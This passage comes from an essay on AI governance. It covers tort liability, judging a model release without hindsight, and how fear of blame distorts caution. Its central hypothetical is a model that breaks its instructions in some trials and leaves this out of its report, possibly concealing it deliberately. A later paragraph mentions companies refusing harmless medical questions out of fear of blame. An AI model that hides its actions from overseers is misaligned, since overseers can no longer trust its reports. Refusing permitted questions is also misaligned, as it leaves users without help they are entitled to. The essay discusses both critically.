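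Other scholars give tort law a smaller role. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that it should mostly fill gaps until governments write proper regulation. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the core problem of frontier AI. The two sides disagree less than Weil's title implies, since a court can make a company pay for a risk without deciding in advance which safety techniques the company must use, and a regulator can stop a release before anyone gets hurt.

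According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, American law fell short of Weil's proposal when he made it because victims generally had to prove negligence and the law greatly limited punitive damages. Courts have since begun to hear claims about harms that have already happened. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, partly on the theory that its app was a defective product, and in January 2026 the parties agreed to settle. The European Union has gone further for ordinary injuries, with new rules that treat software as a product and make manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. The rules cover products sold after December 9, 2026. But they compensate victims and don't punish companies for disasters that might have happened, and the European Commission dropped a separate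 proposal on AI liability in 2025.

### Judging without the ending

A predicted verdict from later generations is most useful as a test of a decision when it doesn't depend on the outcome. A developer can ask whether someone who knew what the developer knows now, but not how things turned out, would condemn the decision.

Suppose a company has a new model ready for release. In 3 of 200 trials, the model did something its instructions forbade and left it out of its report. Some researchers think the instructions were confusing, and others think the model was hiding what it had done. Six more weeks of testing would probably settle this, but a rival will release a similar model in two weeks. If the company releases the model now and nothing happens, people will forget the three trials, but if the model later conceals something that kills people, those trials will look like proof that the company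 knew it could do this.

The judge who does not know the ending sees only the file. She would want to know whether the company had decided before the test what result would stop the release, whether the worried researchers had reached the person in charge, and what a delay would have cost. Suppose the researchers put a 10 percent chance on deliberate concealment, and a 1 percent chance on a model with that habit causing a disaster that kills 10,000 people. Releasing it now then carries an expected toll of

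0.10 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 10 deaths

If the extra tests would catch the fault four times out of five, waiting would save eight of those lives. The judge should excuse an immediate release only if having the model six weeks earlier is worth more than those eight lives. This would be hard to show for a slightly better chatbot, whose users can keep the old one, but easier for a model that finds tumors doctors miss. The company might also release the model to a few closely watched customers, which could provide much of the benefit at less risk.

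She would see less reason to wait if the rival's model probably has the same fault, because a disaster may then come anyway and waiting saves fewer lives. Going first would also count in favor of release if it let the company persuade the whole industry to run the missing tests. Losing customers to the rival would explain the company's hurry but not excuse it. On these figures she would probably condemn the release of the chatbot even if nothing went wrong. She would excuse a company that waited, tested well and then had a disaster that nobody could have foreseen.

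The phrase "what the developer knows" has to include what it could reasonably have found out. Otherwise, a company could pass the test by canceling the trials. The test also leaves open how much risk is acceptable. A cancer patient and a healthy parent could read the same file, without knowing how things turned out, and disagree about the six weeks. Changing perspective will not resolve that disagreement, and a company that consults only people who resemble its own staff can predict the answer it will get.

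The judge doesn't know how the race will end, and neither does anyone alive now. Like later generations, she also has no stock in the company, no career there and no rival to beat. A company can find people like that today. Outside evaluators of the kind Anthropic has begun to admit could act as judges if they had no financial stake and could see the whole file. They should write down their opinion before the release, so that neither they nor the company can adjust it after learning the result.

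### What fear of blame does to people

People who act mainly to avoid blame often make things worse, for example by keeping fewer records. The tobacco companies' internal papers ruined their defense, so a cautious lawyer might advise an AI company's researchers not to write down what they think. Weil's proposal could add to the problem, since the damages would follow incidents that come to light. Aviation has partly solved this problem. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots and others, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly.

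Fear of blame can also make people careful in the wrong places. In a survey David Studdert and colleagues published in 2005, 93 percent of 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties with many lawsuits said they practiced defensive medicine, such as ordering tests mainly to protect themselves. About four in ten had recently restricted their practice, for instance by avoiding risky procedures or patients. The doctors had reason to exaggerate because they were in the middle of a dispute over insurance costs. Still, AI companies face a similar temptation to refuse harmless medical questions, which protects them from complaints but doesn't reduce the risk of losing control of their systems.

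Fear of blame can even encourage companies to race. John Maynard Keynes remarked in 1936 that it is better for one's reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally. If the other leading companies test their models for six weeks before release, a company that tests for six months will have to explain the delay to shareholders, while one that also tests for six weeks can point to the others if something goes wrong. The public would accept that defense much more readily than it should.

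The most dangerous response to predicted condemnation is to try to control the verdict. The American general Curtis LeMay commanded the bombers that burned much of Tokyo in March 1945. Robert McNamara, who served under him, recalled in the 2003 film *The Fog of War* that LeMay said they would have been prosecuted as war criminals if their side had lost. A leader who thinks this way treats predicted condemnation as a reason to win. If advanced AI let the winner shape later opinion, then the worse the leader's conduct had been, the more he would have to gain by pressing on. Winning would not improve the verdict of the judge who does not know how the race ended.
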